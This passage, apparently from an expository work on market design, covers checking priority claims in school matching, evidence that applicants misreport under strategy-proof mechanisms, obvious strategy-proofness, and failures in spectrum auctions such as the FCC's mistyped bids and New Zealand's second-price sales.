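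Their procedure runs deferred acceptance and applies this test every time a school chooses among applicants. The school checks one pivotal claim, records the result and repeats the test until no pivotal claims remain. It then makes the same choice as if it had checked every claim. Because this holds at every step, the procedure produces the same applications, rejections and final assignment as a match in which every claim is checked. In the original example, student 2's claim is pivotal in the first round, so school a would discover the lie before rejecting student 1.

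If checks are always accurate and a false claim leaves the applicant with only the ordinary priority, the procedure is also strategy-proof for preferences and priority claims together, so an applicant never gains from a false claim. The model does not cover rules like Boston's former walk-zone policy, which gave different seats at the same school different priorities. The procedure also would not have caught the Lab School's error, because the school itself produced the wrong ranking.

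Bansal and colleagues measured the savings in 300 simulated markets, each with 50 schools of 20 seats and 1,000 students who each listed ten schools. All claims were true.

| Claims checked | Average number of checks |
|---|---|
| Every claim, before the match | 4,214 |
| Each claim when the student first applies to that school | 1,577 |
| Pivotal claims only | 1,000 |
| Claims of provisional winners only | 803 |

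Checking only pivotal claims takes 76 percent less work than checking every claim, but just waiting until a student applies eliminates nearly two-thirds of the checks. When 30 percent of claims were false, the average number of checks rose to 1,142. The savings in a real city could differ, partly because the model counts claims at different schools separately, even though one proof of address might settle several.

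Under the option in the last row of the table, the authority would accept every claim during the match, then check only those from students with a provisional place. This seems to take even less work, but it can fail because a false claim may change other students' assignments even if the student who made it gets no place.

Suppose Elm School and Oak School have one seat each. Nora prefers Elm to Oak, Omar wants only Elm, and Pia prefers Oak to Elm. Both schools normally rank Nora first, and Oak ranks Pia above Omar. Omar falsely claims priority at Elm, where Pia has a genuine claim to even higher priority.

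1. Nora and Omar apply to Elm, and Pia applies to Oak. Elm believes Omar and rejects Nora.
2. Nora applies to Oak and displaces Pia.
3. Pia applies to Elm, where her higher priority displaces Omar.

Omar is unmatched, so nobody checks his claim. The authority checks Pia's claim at Elm, finds it genuine and approves the result. But without Omar's lie, Nora would have got Elm and Pia would have got Oak, their first choices.

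To see how often this happens, Bansal and colleagues falsified 12,500 claims, one at a time, that were pivotal at some point but did not belong to a provisional winner at the school concerned. Only 37 of the false claims (about 0.3 percent) altered the final match, but each of those 37 changed the places of 4.2 students on average.

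## Applicants who misreport when truth-telling is optimal

In 2014, Israel's graduate programmes in psychology began using a version of deferred acceptance for admissions. The organisers told applicants in many ways that ranking programmes honestly was their best strategy. Even so, nearly a fifth of the lists that researchers could check did not match the applicant's true preferences.

These misreports do not contradict strategy-proofness, because the applicants gained nothing by them, but they can undermine stability. Even if the program and the official records are perfect, an applicant who leaves out a school that would have admitted them can form a blocking pair with it.

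### What a dominated list looks like

Researchers seldom know what applicants want, so they usually can't tell whether applicants have ranked their choices honestly. They can sometimes tell when a programme offers places on the same course with and without funding and applicants rank the two separately, because almost anyone would rather have the funding.

Suppose Dana lists the unfunded place on a course first and the funded place second. If she gets the unfunded place, she never applies for the funded one. If she swapped the two, she would get the funded place whenever she ranked high enough for it, and otherwise the same result as before. Her original list is therefore dominated. A list that leaves off the funded place is also dominated, provided that adding it is free.

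Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018), in *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, call the first error flipping and the second dropping. Their sample list from Hungary has both:

| Rank | Programme | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biology, Eötvös Loránd University | No |
| 2 | Applied economics, Corvinus University | No |
| 3 | Biology, Eötvös Loránd University | Yes |
| 4 | Mathematics, Eötvös Loránd University | Yes |

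The applicant flips the two biology options and drops the funded place in economics.

### Psychology in Israel and college admissions in Hungary

Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, examined the first two years of the Israeli match and found 704 lists that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones. Of these, 137 (19.5 percent) contained a flip or a drop. Flips appeared in 73 lists and drops in 68, including four lists with both errors.

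A good reason for these lists is hard to find. Funding came with no obligations, and other people took it as a sign of ability. The organisers promised never to publish anyone's list. The applicants were well educated and had months to learn the rules. The true rate of misreporting may be higher than 19.5 percent, because this method can't detect an applicant who put their favourite programme second. The published version, *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* (2021), adds that surveys point to other kinds of misreporting.

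Hungary's system is far larger, with about 100,000 applicants a year to bachelor's programmes. Its guarantee is weaker than Israel's because applicants pay extra for each programme after the third and, since 2012, can list only a limited number. The theorem therefore covers only the order of their lists, as it did under New York's former limit. Applicants also can't gain by leaving out the funded version of a programme they have listed, because adding it costs nothing and doesn't count towards the limit. The application form shows the two versions next to each other.

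Even so, *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) reports that 11 percent of applicants gave up a free chance of a tuition waiver. *Strategic 'Mistakes'* (Artemov, Che and He, 2017) also found dominated lists in Australian college admissions.

### American medical students

The residency match has no pairs of funded and unfunded posts, so researchers have relied on surveys and experiments. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) surveyed students who had just taken part in the match. Of 579 respondents, 17 percent said their list did not show their true order of preference. Only 5 percent gave a strategic reason. The others cited reasons such as family and location, or said they had made a mistake.

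Some of those 17 percent may not have misreported. A student who ranks a hospital first because a partner lives nearby does prefer that hospital overall. But survey answers can also understate misreporting. Hassidim and colleagues compared what Israeli applicants said with the lists they had submitted, and found that fewer people admitted to misreporting than had done it.

Rees-Jones and a colleague later avoided both difficulties by assigning participants their preferences. They recruited 1,714 medical students immediately after the residency match and gave them a similar matching task with money at stake, in which 23 percent misreported. These students had recently had good reason to learn how to rank honestly, so the figure is more worrying than it would be for undergraduates.

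In a smaller survey of third-year students at one medical school, taken before their match, *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) found that 88 of 140 said their own "perceived competitiveness" would influence their list at least moderately. It shouldn't influence the order at all. A later letter, *Response to “Misunderstanding the Match”* (Schnapp and colleagues, 2021), accepted that some changes are reasonable, because people tend to like those who like them, and a programme that shows strong interest may also offer better mentoring. In these cases the student's preferences have changed, so the new list is honest.

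### Parents in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments on school choice have mostly used university students, though parents are the ones who fill in the forms. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) recruited 324 parents and 216 students in Essex, England, and put them in groups of 18 to compete for 18 seats at seven schools. Each participant got £55 for a place at their best school and as little as £2 for one at their worst. Participants knew how many seats each school had and how many people it ranked above them.

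Only 26 percent of the parents and 22 percent of the students who faced deferred acceptance submitted the true order. These rates are near the low end of earlier estimates from similar experiments, which range from 16 percent to over 90 percent. One reason is that the researchers counted a list as honest only if all seven schools were in the right order, so even swapping the two worst schools counted as a misreport.

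Participants who were certain of a place at their best school provide a stricter test of understanding. If the £55 school has four seats and ranks only three people above a participant, that participant will get in by listing it first. Under deferred acceptance, 1 of 24 parents in this position failed to list it first, compared with 16 of 48 students. Parents and students misreported about equally often overall, but the parents' misreports look more deliberate.

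### Why applicants misreport

#### Belief that a choice is out of reach

The best evidence concerns applicants who think they have little chance. In December 2011, two months before applications were due, the Hungarian government cut the number of funded places to save money. Funded places in business and economics fell from 4,900 to 250. Business, law and social sciences together lost 81 percent of their funded places, while other fields lost 7 percent. Shorrer and Sóvágó found that the rate of flipping and dropping more than quadrupled in the fields with severe cuts.

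The same reform required funded students to work in Hungary after graduating or repay the money, which could have made funding less attractive. But this rule applied in every field, so it does not easily explain the difference between fields. In *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (2024), Shorrer and Sóvágó also compared programmes on the same person's list, using lists from before the reform. Applicants made more of these errors with programmes where funding was harder to get. Differences between people, such as intelligence or trust in the system, can't explain that pattern.

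A laboratory experiment by the economist Shengwu Li supports the same explanation. Participants ranked prizes after learning a random score that affected how early they would choose. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that nearly 30 percent of the rankings were false, and that people with poor scores misreported far more often. Because the scores were random, the poor prospects must have caused the difference.

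Some applicants believe they will not match at a programme because the programme told them so. *Ethical violations and discriminatory behavior in the MedPhys Match* reports two surveys of applicants for medical physics residencies, in which a tenth of respondents said that at least one programme had told them this. About three-quarters of this group said it had affected their ranking.

Applicants' own estimates of their chances are often wrong too. In Chile's college admissions, students treat near-certain outcomes as less certain than they are, and they underestimate the risk of getting no place. At least 1 percent of them would do better by listing more programmes. Kapor and colleagues surveyed families in New Haven, Connecticut, and found that parents also misjudged their children's chances. New Haven used a mechanism like Boston's old one, under which a family needs good estimates to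 choose well. Families don't need these estimates under deferred acceptance, but wrong estimates can still hurt those who use them to decide what to list.

#### Fear of rejection

Some applicants may leave a long shot off their list to avoid disappointment. In one version of this idea, which economists call expectations-based loss aversion, listing a prestigious programme gives an applicant hope, and the likely rejection then hurts more than the small chance of success is worth. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin have proposed this as an explanation for misreporting, as have Meisner and von Wangenheim.

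The theorem that truth-telling is optimal assumes that applicants care only about where they are placed. If they also care about how it feels to be turned down, misreporting may not be a mistake. Shorrer and Sóvágó acknowledge that self-image could matter in a similar way.

This explanation and the belief that a choice is out of reach both predict more misreporting when the chances are poor, so the Hungarian results fit both about equally well. Neither explains why some students in Essex didn't put a school worth £55 first when they were guaranteed a place there. They had no rejection to fear, so they had probably misunderstood something.

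#### Misunderstanding

Hassidim and colleagues think most of the Israeli misreports came from misunderstanding how the match works. People make such errors even in very simple settings. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment by Cason and Plott in which participants named a selling price for a card worth exactly two dollars. The procedure worked like a second-price auction against a random price, so the best price to name was two dollars. Five out of six participants named a different price on their first try.

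Applicants can understand a mechanism's rules without seeing that honesty is their best strategy. In Essex, 88 percent of the parents passed a quiz on their mechanism, but most of them still misreported. To see why honesty is optimal, an applicant has to compare an honest list with a dishonest one in every situation that other people's lists might create. Many people find this kind of reasoning difficult.

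If difficulty were the only reason people misreport, cleverer people should report more honestly. Earlier laboratory experiments found that they do under deferred acceptance, including the one with the 1,714 medical students. But Freer and colleagues found that participants with higher scores on a reasoning test were less likely to report honestly. Some people may be clever enough to look for a way to gain by misreporting, but not to see that there isn't one.

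#### Distrust

An applicant might understand the official advice but not believe it, suspecting, for example, that a department will see their list or that asking for funding will count against them. There is little direct evidence for this. In Israel, applicants who had read the frequently asked questions were less likely to rank a funded place below an unfunded one, but this may be because careful people are more likely to read them.

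Applicants in Hungary have good reason to trust the matching system. After each match, the authorities publish the lowest score that earned a place in each programme, so applicants can check that they got the highest choice on their list for which they qualified. Misreporting is still common there. Distrust may affect some applicants, but letting people check the results evidently does not eliminate misreporting.

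#### Difficulty in stating preferences

People can also misreport without any strategy in mind. Budish and Kessler studied this at the Wharton School, where a proposed mechanism would assign students whole schedules of courses. Students scored the courses they wanted and could adjust the scores for particular combinations. They then chose between pairs of schedules, and some of their choices contradicted their scores. They were better at reporting which course they preferred than how strongly they preferred it.

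The mechanism's efficiency and fairness guarantees applied to students' reported preferences, so reporting errors reduced its benefits. Students still tended to prefer its schedules to those from the school's existing auction, and Wharton adopted the new mechanism. This problem is probably smaller in school choice, where applicants only have to submit a ranked list of schools, which contains much less information.

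### What misreports cost

A defender of deferred acceptance can reply that most of these errors are harmless. If Dana had no chance of a funded place, her ranking of it made no difference. Artemov, Che and He (2023), in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, compared the three studies of funded and unfunded places. The last column gives the share of people with a dominated list who would have got a different place by correcting it.

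| Country | Applicants whose lists could reveal an error | Share who made one | Share of those errors that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 92,777 | 17% | 4–9% |
| Australia | 2,915 | 35% | 1–20% |
| Israel | 672 | 19% | 2–8% |

The ranges are wide because researchers have to guess where a missing or misplaced option belonged on the list. In Israel, between three and ten people lost out.

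These figures support the reply, but the Hungarian row comes from an earlier version of the study. In the 2023 article, Shorrer and Sóvágó estimate that between 12.3 and 18.7 percent of the dominated choices were costly, with an average loss of $6,600. Since 11 percent of applicants made such a choice, only one or two in every hundred lost a waiver or another place they would have preferred. The method counts only errors about funding, so it misses any harm from leaving out a better university.

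In the Essex experiment, the researchers set the parents' preferences, so they could count every kind of misreport. About 80 of the 108 parents under deferred acceptance misreported. None of them got a better school as a result, and fourteen got a worse one, on average more than two places further down their true list.

Freer and colleagues also tested two mechanisms that are not strategy-proof. One adjusts the result of deferred acceptance to give some students better schools, and the other ignores priorities and gets students as high up their lists as possible on average. Parents misreported about as often under these mechanisms as under deferred acceptance, so strategy-proofness did not make them more honest. But they hurt themselves more often, in 27 and 41 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent under deferred acceptance. Deferred acceptance limited the damage partly because most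 misreports under it changed nothing.

#### Who loses and who gains

Applicants with weaker academic records misreport more often. In Israel, applicants whom no programme would accept on any terms were twice as likely to submit a visibly false list. Many of those who misreported had nothing to lose by it, which helps explain why so few of the errors mattered.

In Hungary, applicants from richer families also made more of these errors than others with similar records. When such an applicant gives up a waiver, it goes to someone who narrowly missed one and who tends to be poorer. Shorrer and Sóvágó found that the errors therefore moved money from richer to poorer students. The errors also increased college enrollment, because many poorer applicants list only funded places and would not have enrolled without one. A government might welcome both effects, but neither it nor the applicants who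 lost the money intended them.

#### A theorem about mistaken applicants

Artemov and colleagues proved a formal version of the defence of deferred acceptance. In their model, each college ranks applicants by score and has a cut-off, the lowest score it admits. An assignment is stable if everyone gets their favourite among the colleges whose cut-offs they meet. As the number of applicants and seats grows, the cut-offs become predictable, so applicants risk almost nothing by leaving out-of-reach colleges off their lists.

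Under the theorem, almost every applicant may submit a false list, even if all of them come very close to the best result they could get. But the final assignment still approaches the stable one that honest lists would produce. The theorem also requires a varied population of applicants and at least a small chance that any of them will report honestly. Without such conditions, even a large market can stay unstable because of rejection chains like the one that gave Finn no reason to list Hill School.

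The theorem's weak point is its assumption that people make only errors that lose them almost nothing. Applicants can avoid larger errors if they know the cut-offs, but not if they misjudge their chances, and the average Hungarian loss of $6,600 is not negligible. The theorem gives a good reason to expect deferred acceptance to work well overall despite false lists, but it does not protect a pessimistic applicant who would have got in with a truthful list.

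#### Misreports in research and policy

Even a harmless misreport can mislead a school authority. If families leave out popular schools that they don't expect to get, those schools look less popular than they are. If families rank nearby schools higher because they have priority there, officials may conclude that parents care more about distance than parents actually do.

The problem is greatest when an authority wants to predict the effect of a new policy. If a reform opens selective schools to disadvantaged students, some students who had left them off their lists could now get in. In simulations by Artemov and colleagues, assuming that everyone would submit the same list after a reform led to predicting the wrong school for 40 percent of students. Estimating preferences only from the schools each student could have got into reduced the error to 4.5 percent.

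The reruns of Boston's assignments also assumed that families would submit the same lists. Their main finding is fairly safe, because removing the neighbourhood priority changed so little. The predicted gains from reversing the seat order are less certain, since some families might have listed different schools once their chances changed.

In their review *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design*, Rees-Jones and Shorrer call the existence of such mistakes "clearly established", but concede that most of their colleagues do not yet treat the mistakes as central to their daily work.

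### Obvious strategy-proofness

In 2017 Li proposed a stricter standard for mechanisms, called obvious strategy-proofness, which requires that people can see why honesty is best without working through every case. Whenever a participant has to choose, the worst possible result of following the honest strategy must be at least as good as the best possible result of departing from it.

The second-price auction fails this test. Suppose an item is worth $10 to a bidder. The worst result of bidding $10 is to win nothing, which is worse than the best result of bidding $12, winning the item for free and gaining $10. Honest bidding is still optimal, but the bidder has to consider each possible rival bid separately to see why.

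An ascending auction with the same outcome passes the test. The price rises steadily, bidders drop out, and the last one left pays the price at which the final rival quit. While the price is below $10, the bidder can stay in and plan to leave at $10, which at worst gains nothing, the same as quitting now. Once the price passes $10, quitting gains nothing and staying can only bring a loss.

Li found more honest play in the ascending auction than in the sealed one, and a similar difference when people took prizes in order of priority. In that experiment, 64 percent of rounds ended as they would have with honest play when people submitted ranked lists in advance, compared with 93 percent when each person picked from the remaining prizes on their turn.

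School systems can't fully adopt this solution. Zhang reports that Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no stable mechanism is obviously strategy-proof for all possible school priorities. A city that wants a procedure that is obviously strategy-proof in Li's sense must therefore give up stability or restrict how schools rank students.

#### Which part of the redesign helps

Later experiments suggest that Li's explanation is incomplete. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch added an auction in which people submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising clock carry them out. Like the ordinary sealed auction, this one is not obviously strategy-proof, yet it removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed and ascending auctions. Letting people bid during the auction, the feature that makes honesty obvious in Li's sense, accounted for another 12 percent of the difference,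 which could be chance. Showing them when rivals dropped out accounted for nearly 40 percent.

Zhang thinks the clock helps because it leads people to compare each bid with the next one up. Bids of $3 and $4 give different results only if the highest rival bid lies in one small range, so the better one is easy to see. Someone who keeps moving to the better neighbouring bid will arrive at the honest one. This also works for ranked lists, where a person can swap two adjacent schools at a time. But people who watch the clock also see the results of their earlier bids, so they may just be learning from experience.

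Other redesigns have had mixed results:

- Bó and Hakimov asked people to pick one object at a time instead of submitting a list. When people took turns by priority, honest play rose only from 72 to 75 percent, which could be chance. An obviously strategy-proof version raised it to 98 percent, but people received no better objects.
- The same researchers let students apply to one college at a time under a version of deferred acceptance and see each result before applying again. More students applied in their true order, and more of the final assignments were stable. However, this version loses the original guarantee, because applying in true order is best only if others behave as expected.
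- Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2026) tested an obviously strategy-proof way to ration a good. People chose the best action more often, but the group reached the intended result no more often.

### Clearer descriptions of the same mechanism

An easier approach is to keep the mechanism and change the explanation. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) proposes a "menu description", which tells an applicant that other people's lists determine a menu of schools and that the applicant will get whichever school on the menu they ranked highest. Since an applicant's own list can't change the menu, they should clearly rank honestly.

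For deferred acceptance, the organisers can find an applicant's menu by running the procedure without that applicant and with schools making the offers. The menu contains every school that has a free seat after this run or admitted someone it ranks below the applicant. In the three-student market described at the start, running the procedure without student 2 assigns student 1 to a and student 3 to b. Student 2's menu contains only b, because b ranks student 2 above student 3 but a ranks student 1 above student 2. Student 2 therefore gets b, as before.

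This calculation is very different from the usual account of deferred acceptance, in which students apply down their lists. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that any description that has applicants apply in order, works out the whole assignment and also shows one applicant their menu must keep track of far more information than a single provisional assignment. A school system can explain how the whole match works or show why honesty is best, but it can't easily do both in one account.

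#### An experiment with five descriptions

In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested these ideas on 542 people, some at Cornell University and others online. Each person received one of five descriptions, competed with three computer players for four prizes over ten rounds of deferred acceptance, and then took a test on strategy-proofness. One question described someone who ranked B first and A second but got C, and asked whether they might have got A by ranking it first. The answer is no, because otherwise a person who truly preferred B, then A, then C could have gained by lying.

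| Description | Average score on the test | Rounds with honest ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Usual account of how the procedure works | 56% | 56% |
| Menu, with the full calculation | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
| Menu, without the calculation | 71% | 59% |

Teaching people the procedure did not teach them that honesty was optimal. Of those given the usual description, 76 percent could work out an assignment correctly at the first attempt, but the group scored hardly better on the test of whether they understood that honesty was optimal than people who had learned almost nothing. The description that explained both the menu and how to calculate it was harder to follow and helped no more. The short version, which explained the menu without the calculation, worked best.

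Even the short version had little effect on what people did. The rate of honest ranking differed by 11 percentage points between the best and worst descriptions. People who scored above roughly 75 to 80 percent on the test usually ranked honestly in most rounds, while everyone below that level did so about half the time. This suggests that a slightly better explanation may help little unless it gets someone all the way to understanding. But careful people may both score well and rank honestly, in which case raising someone's score would do less than the pattern implies.

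In a second-price auction with five bidders, a menu description told people that their rivals' bids set a price at which they could choose whether to buy. This made no difference to their bids, according to Zhang's review of the evidence. But a similar description helped in a voting experiment.

### Telling applicants their chances

If applicants misreport because they misjudge their chances, giving them better information about those chances might help more than explaining the theorem better. In Chile, researchers and officials gave college applicants personalised information about their chances of admission while they could still change their lists. This reduced application mistakes and the risk of ending up without a place, mainly because applicants corrected their beliefs about the programmes at the bottom of their lists.

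In an experiment described in *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, participants who learned both their priority and the number of seats produced less justified envy than those who learned only their priority, but some envy remained. Participants continued to misreport based on their beliefs even in a version where honesty was supposed to be obviously the best choice.

Information about chances may lead applicants to add places that are easier to get than they thought, but it could also lead them to drop places that are harder to get, as Hungarian applicants did when funded places became scarce. A school system that publishes admission chances therefore has to tell families, in the same message, that a small chance is no reason to leave a school out.

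## Mistyped bids and other failures in spectrum auctions

In the winter of 1995–96, several companies in American spectrum auctions bid ten times what they had intended, and one bid a thousand times its intended amount. They made these mistakes even though companies that bid for spectrum can hire economists and so should understand the rules better than families choosing schools. Elsewhere, governments sold licences for almost nothing or to companies that could not pay. Only some of these failures involved a broken guarantee.

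### The simultaneous multiple-round auction

In 1993 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American airwaves, to start auctioning licences. The FCC had never run an auction. It adopted a design based largely on a proposal by the economists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson and a similar one by Preston McAfee.

Milgrom (2020), in *Auction Research Evolving*, traces the idea to silent auctions at charity events. Every item is on sale at once, and guests write rising bids on a sheet of paper beside each one. Guests can switch to another item when their favourite becomes too expensive. They can also cheat the system a little by bidding in the last few seconds, when nobody has time to respond. The simultaneous multiple-round auction keeps the first feature and removes the second:

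1. All the licences are on sale together. In each round, companies submit sealed bids on the licences they want, and each bid must beat the current high bid by a set increment, such as 5 or 10 percent.
2. After the round, the FCC publishes the high bids, and companies plan their next move.
3. Under an "activity rule", a company cannot bid for more spectrum in one round than it did in the previous round. Any high bids it already holds count towards its total. The rule stops companies from waiting to see what others do.
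4. Bidding closes on all the licences at the same time, after a round in which nobody makes a new bid.

The FCC first used this design in 1994, when there was no deep theory of why it should work. In 2000, Milgrom published a theorem showing that the final allocation is approximately efficient, with licences going roughly where they are worth most, under two main conditions. First, the licences must be substitutes for every bidder, which means that a rise in the price of some licences never makes a company want fewer of the others. Second, companies must bid straightforwardly, treating the current prices as given and bidding for whatever set of licences is best for them at those prices. "Approximately efficient" means that the allocation would be exactly efficient if some of the companies' values were lower, with no difference larger than one bid increment.

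Unlike strategy-proofness, this guarantee doesn't ensure that companies will want to bid in the way it requires. Suppose three identical licences are on sale, and two companies each want two of them and value each one at $100 million. If both bid straightforwardly, they demand four licences together, and the prices rise to about $100 million. If one company asks for only one licence from the start, demand equals supply and the auction ends at the opening price, so that company gains almost $100 million more than it would have by bidding straightforwardly.

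Companies can also use bids to suggest such a split. Klemperer (2002) describes a 1999 German auction of ten blocks of spectrum, in which each new bid had to exceed the last by at least 10 percent. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Adding 10 percent to 18.18 gives 20, and its rival T-Mobile took this as an offer to split the blocks and bid 20 million on the cheaper five. The auction ended after two rounds with five blocks each. The auction worked as designed, but the theorem did not apply, because neither company was treating prices as given.

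The other condition fails when a company needs several licences together. Suppose a pair of city licences is worth $10 million to a company and either one alone is worth nothing. The company has the high bid of $4 million on one licence when the price of the other rises to $9 million. It can pay $13 million for a pair worth $10 million, or $4 million for a licence it cannot use. Economists call this the exposure problem.

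Bidders can sometimes manage the risk of winning only part of the package they need. In a 2006 auction, the cable company Comcast told its bidding team, which Milgrom advised, to buy coverage in every major American city within a fixed budget or buy nothing. In each round, the team added up the money that all the bidders were risking. When that total stopped rising, the team took it as an estimate of everyone's combined budget, and so of the final prices. The team correctly forecast that Comcast could afford its package.

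### Extra zeros

A multiple-round auction depends on companies seeing real prices, so withdrawing a bid has to cost money. An earlier Australian sale had no penalty for withdrawing. McAfee reports in *Auction Design for the Real World* that withdrawals there lowered one winning price from A$212 million to A$117 million and another from A$177 million to A$77 million. Under the FCC's rule, a company that withdrew a bid had to pay the difference if the eventual winning bid was lower.

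The rule made no allowance for typing errors. Four bidders soon reported making such errors, and the FCC addressed their cases in *Atlanta Trunking Associates, Inc. and MAP Wireless L.L.C.* (1996), *PCS 2000, L.P.* (1996) and a further *Atlanta Trunking Associates, Inc. and MAP Wireless, L.L.C.* order (1997).

| Bidder | Intended bid | Bid entered | Payment after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta Trunking Associates | $125,025 | $125,025,000 | $45,594 |
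| MAP Wireless | $2,268,002 | $22,680,020 | $206,400 |
| PCS 2000 | $18,006,000 | $180,060,000 | $3,273,374 |
| Georgia Independent PCS | $11,972,000 | $119,720,000 | $569,898 |

Atlanta Trunking's bid was more than a thousand times the minimum for that round, and the licence eventually sold for $531,000. The FCC calculated that the full payment would have been $105,740,250, which is less than the difference between the two bids, apparently because the FCC first applied a 15 percent small-business discount.

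PCS 2000's bid was for Norfolk, Virginia. Mayfield (1996), in *Dial "E" for Error*, reported that the company could owe $150 million or more. Two days after the error, another company had the high bid for Norfolk at $19.3 million.

#### Whose mistake it was

MAP and PCS 2000 blamed the FCC's bidding software. An FCC official replied that nothing was wrong with it, according to RCR Wireless' *Bidding Errors in PCS Auction May Add Up to Fines* (1996). She said bidders had almost two hours to enter a bid and the system asked them three times whether they were sure. Some rival bidders agreed, and one pointed out that companies had reported only three mistaken bids among about 11,500 in that auction. Another company, which wanted relief for its own error, replied that the software was "far from fool proof" and that an extra zero had by then appeared in four bids.

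The second argument was better, because careless typing should produce many kinds of error, and the same error several times over suggests a common cause. The FCC warned bidders about a stray zero on 7 February 1996, about two weeks after its official had defended the software. According to the FCC's 1997 order, when a company used the "Go to market" function to jump to a licence, the bid field already contained a zero, with the cursor to its left, so whatever the company typed appeared in front of the zero. A bidder who typed 2268002 and did not delete the zero bid $22,680,020.

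This explanation fits the bids of MAP, PCS 2000 and Georgia Independent, which were each ten times too high, but it accounts for only one of Atlanta Trunking's three extra zeros. The FCC found only that the zero "may have contributed to some confusion".

PCS 2000's account is poor evidence about the software. One of its principals told RCR Wireless that the bid was correct when it left the company. A month after the error, the company withdrew its claim that the FCC's results differed from the bid it believed it had submitted. According to RCR Wireless' *PCS 2000 Licenses Awarded, With Fine* (1997), the FCC accepted the company's later explanation that its former chief executive had made the mistake and then falsified records to hide it. The FCC fined PCS 2000 $1 million for misrepresentation, but still reduced the payment for the withdrawn bid because the bid was a mistake, regardless of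 who had caused it.

#### What a mistake should cost

If the FCC had forgiven every bid that a company called a mistake, a company could have entered a huge bid on purpose, watched how its rivals responded, and then withdrawn it without penalty. The FCC doubted that it could tell such bids from honest errors, so in May 1996 it set payments meant to make faking a mistake unprofitable.

Suppose the minimum bid on a licence is $1.1 million, the increment is $100,000, and a company bids $110 million by mistake.

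- If the company withdraws in the same round, it pays $100,000, or the difference between $1.1 million and the final price if that is more.
- If it withdraws in the next round, it pays $200,000, or the difference between $1.2 million and the final price if that is more.
- If it waits any longer, it pays the full difference between $110 million and the final price.

In the last stage of an auction, only a withdrawal in the same round qualifies for the reduction, because false prices do more damage when bidding is nearly over. PCS 2000 withdrew its bid in the next round, so it owed twice the bid increment for Norfolk, or $3,273,374.

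A year later the FCC waived the other three companies' payments in full because of the stray zero. By then it had changed the screen so that the bid field started blank, and it had added a warning for bids far above the minimum. It could have included the warning from the start. Atlanta Trunking's bid was so high that a very crude test would have caught it, whereas asking bidders three times whether they were sure gave them no new information.

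The interface failed in these cases, and the auction correctly processed the wrong numbers. Milgrom's theorem did not cover these errors, because it concerns the bids that companies mean to make. The withdrawal rule kept the errors from determining who got the licences, although they probably disrupted other companies' plans for a day or two. While the bid for Norfolk stood at $180 million, any company that wanted it had to bid elsewhere or risk losing its right to bid later.

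### Winners who could not pay

Three of the four mistaken bids came in the auction of the "C block", a set of mobile phone licences. The auction's largest failure came later and involved intentional bids. NextWave won licences and defaulted on $4.7 billion, according to *FCC to Grant Full Refunds on NextWave Auction* (Mark, 2002). The FCC seized the licences and auctioned them again, and companies including Verizon won them with bids totalling $16 billion. NextWave sued, arguing that bankruptcy law barred the seizure, and a federal appeals court agreed.

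The new winners had committed billions to spectrum they could not use. Congress blocked a settlement that would have paid NextWave $5.8 billion and given the new winners the licences. In November 2002 the FCC released these bidders from their bids, which freed Verizon alone from a liability of almost $9 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for NextWave in January 2003.

Auction theory usually assumes that bidders will pay what they bid. The FCC had weakened that assumption by offering small businesses favourable financing to bring new companies into the industry. A company that can default has a reason to bid too much. Suppose a licence is equally likely to turn out to be worth $150 million or $50 million, and the winner puts down 10 percent, the share that the FCC required within five business days in its July 1994 auctions. A company that must pay in full should bid no more than $100 million,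 but one that will default if the licence is worth only $50 million can bid $130 million and still profit on average, because it is as likely to gain $20 million as to lose its $13 million deposit.

That company would also outbid a rival to whom the licence was certain to be worth $120 million. An auction with easy credit can therefore select the companies most likely to default, even if none of them plans to. The guarantee of efficiency did not apply to such bids, and anyone could have known this without seeing inside the auction software, because the financing terms were public before the bidding started.

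### New Zealand's second-price sales

New Zealand began selling spectrum rights in 1990, four years before the United States. According to Radio Spectrum Management's government page *About spectrum auctions*, it sold them by tender at first and held its first auction in 1996, but economists would call the early tenders auctions too. On a consulting firm's advice, those tenders used Vickrey's second-price rule, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

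The results embarrassed the government. *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (Milgrom 2004) quotes a 1994 article by the economist John McMillan, who found that one company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, while another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The consultants had projected revenue of NZ$250 million, but the sales raised NZ$36 million.

The sales had no reserve price, the minimum that a seller will accept. Vickrey's theorem guarantees that honest bidding is optimal, and a bid of NZ$7 million against a rival's NZ$5,000 is consistent with that. The theorem doesn't guarantee the revenue that the seller wanted in these extreme cases. A reserve price would have helped without weakening the guarantee, because it works like a rival bid submitted by the seller, and honest bidding is optimal whatever the rival bids are. However, the licence goes unsold if no bid reaches the reserve.

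The government responded by making winners pay their own bids. This hid their profits from the public but did not necessarily raise prices, because companies bid less under that rule. Vickrey had shown that, when bidders' values are drawn independently from the same range, the two rules bring in the same revenue on average.

New Zealand also applied Vickrey's theorem to a case it doesn't cover. The proof is about a single item, but one of the sales offered seven almost identical television licences in seven simultaneous second-price auctions. A company that wanted one licence could not simply bid its value. If it bid on all seven, it might win several, and if it bid on only one, it might pick the one everybody else wanted.

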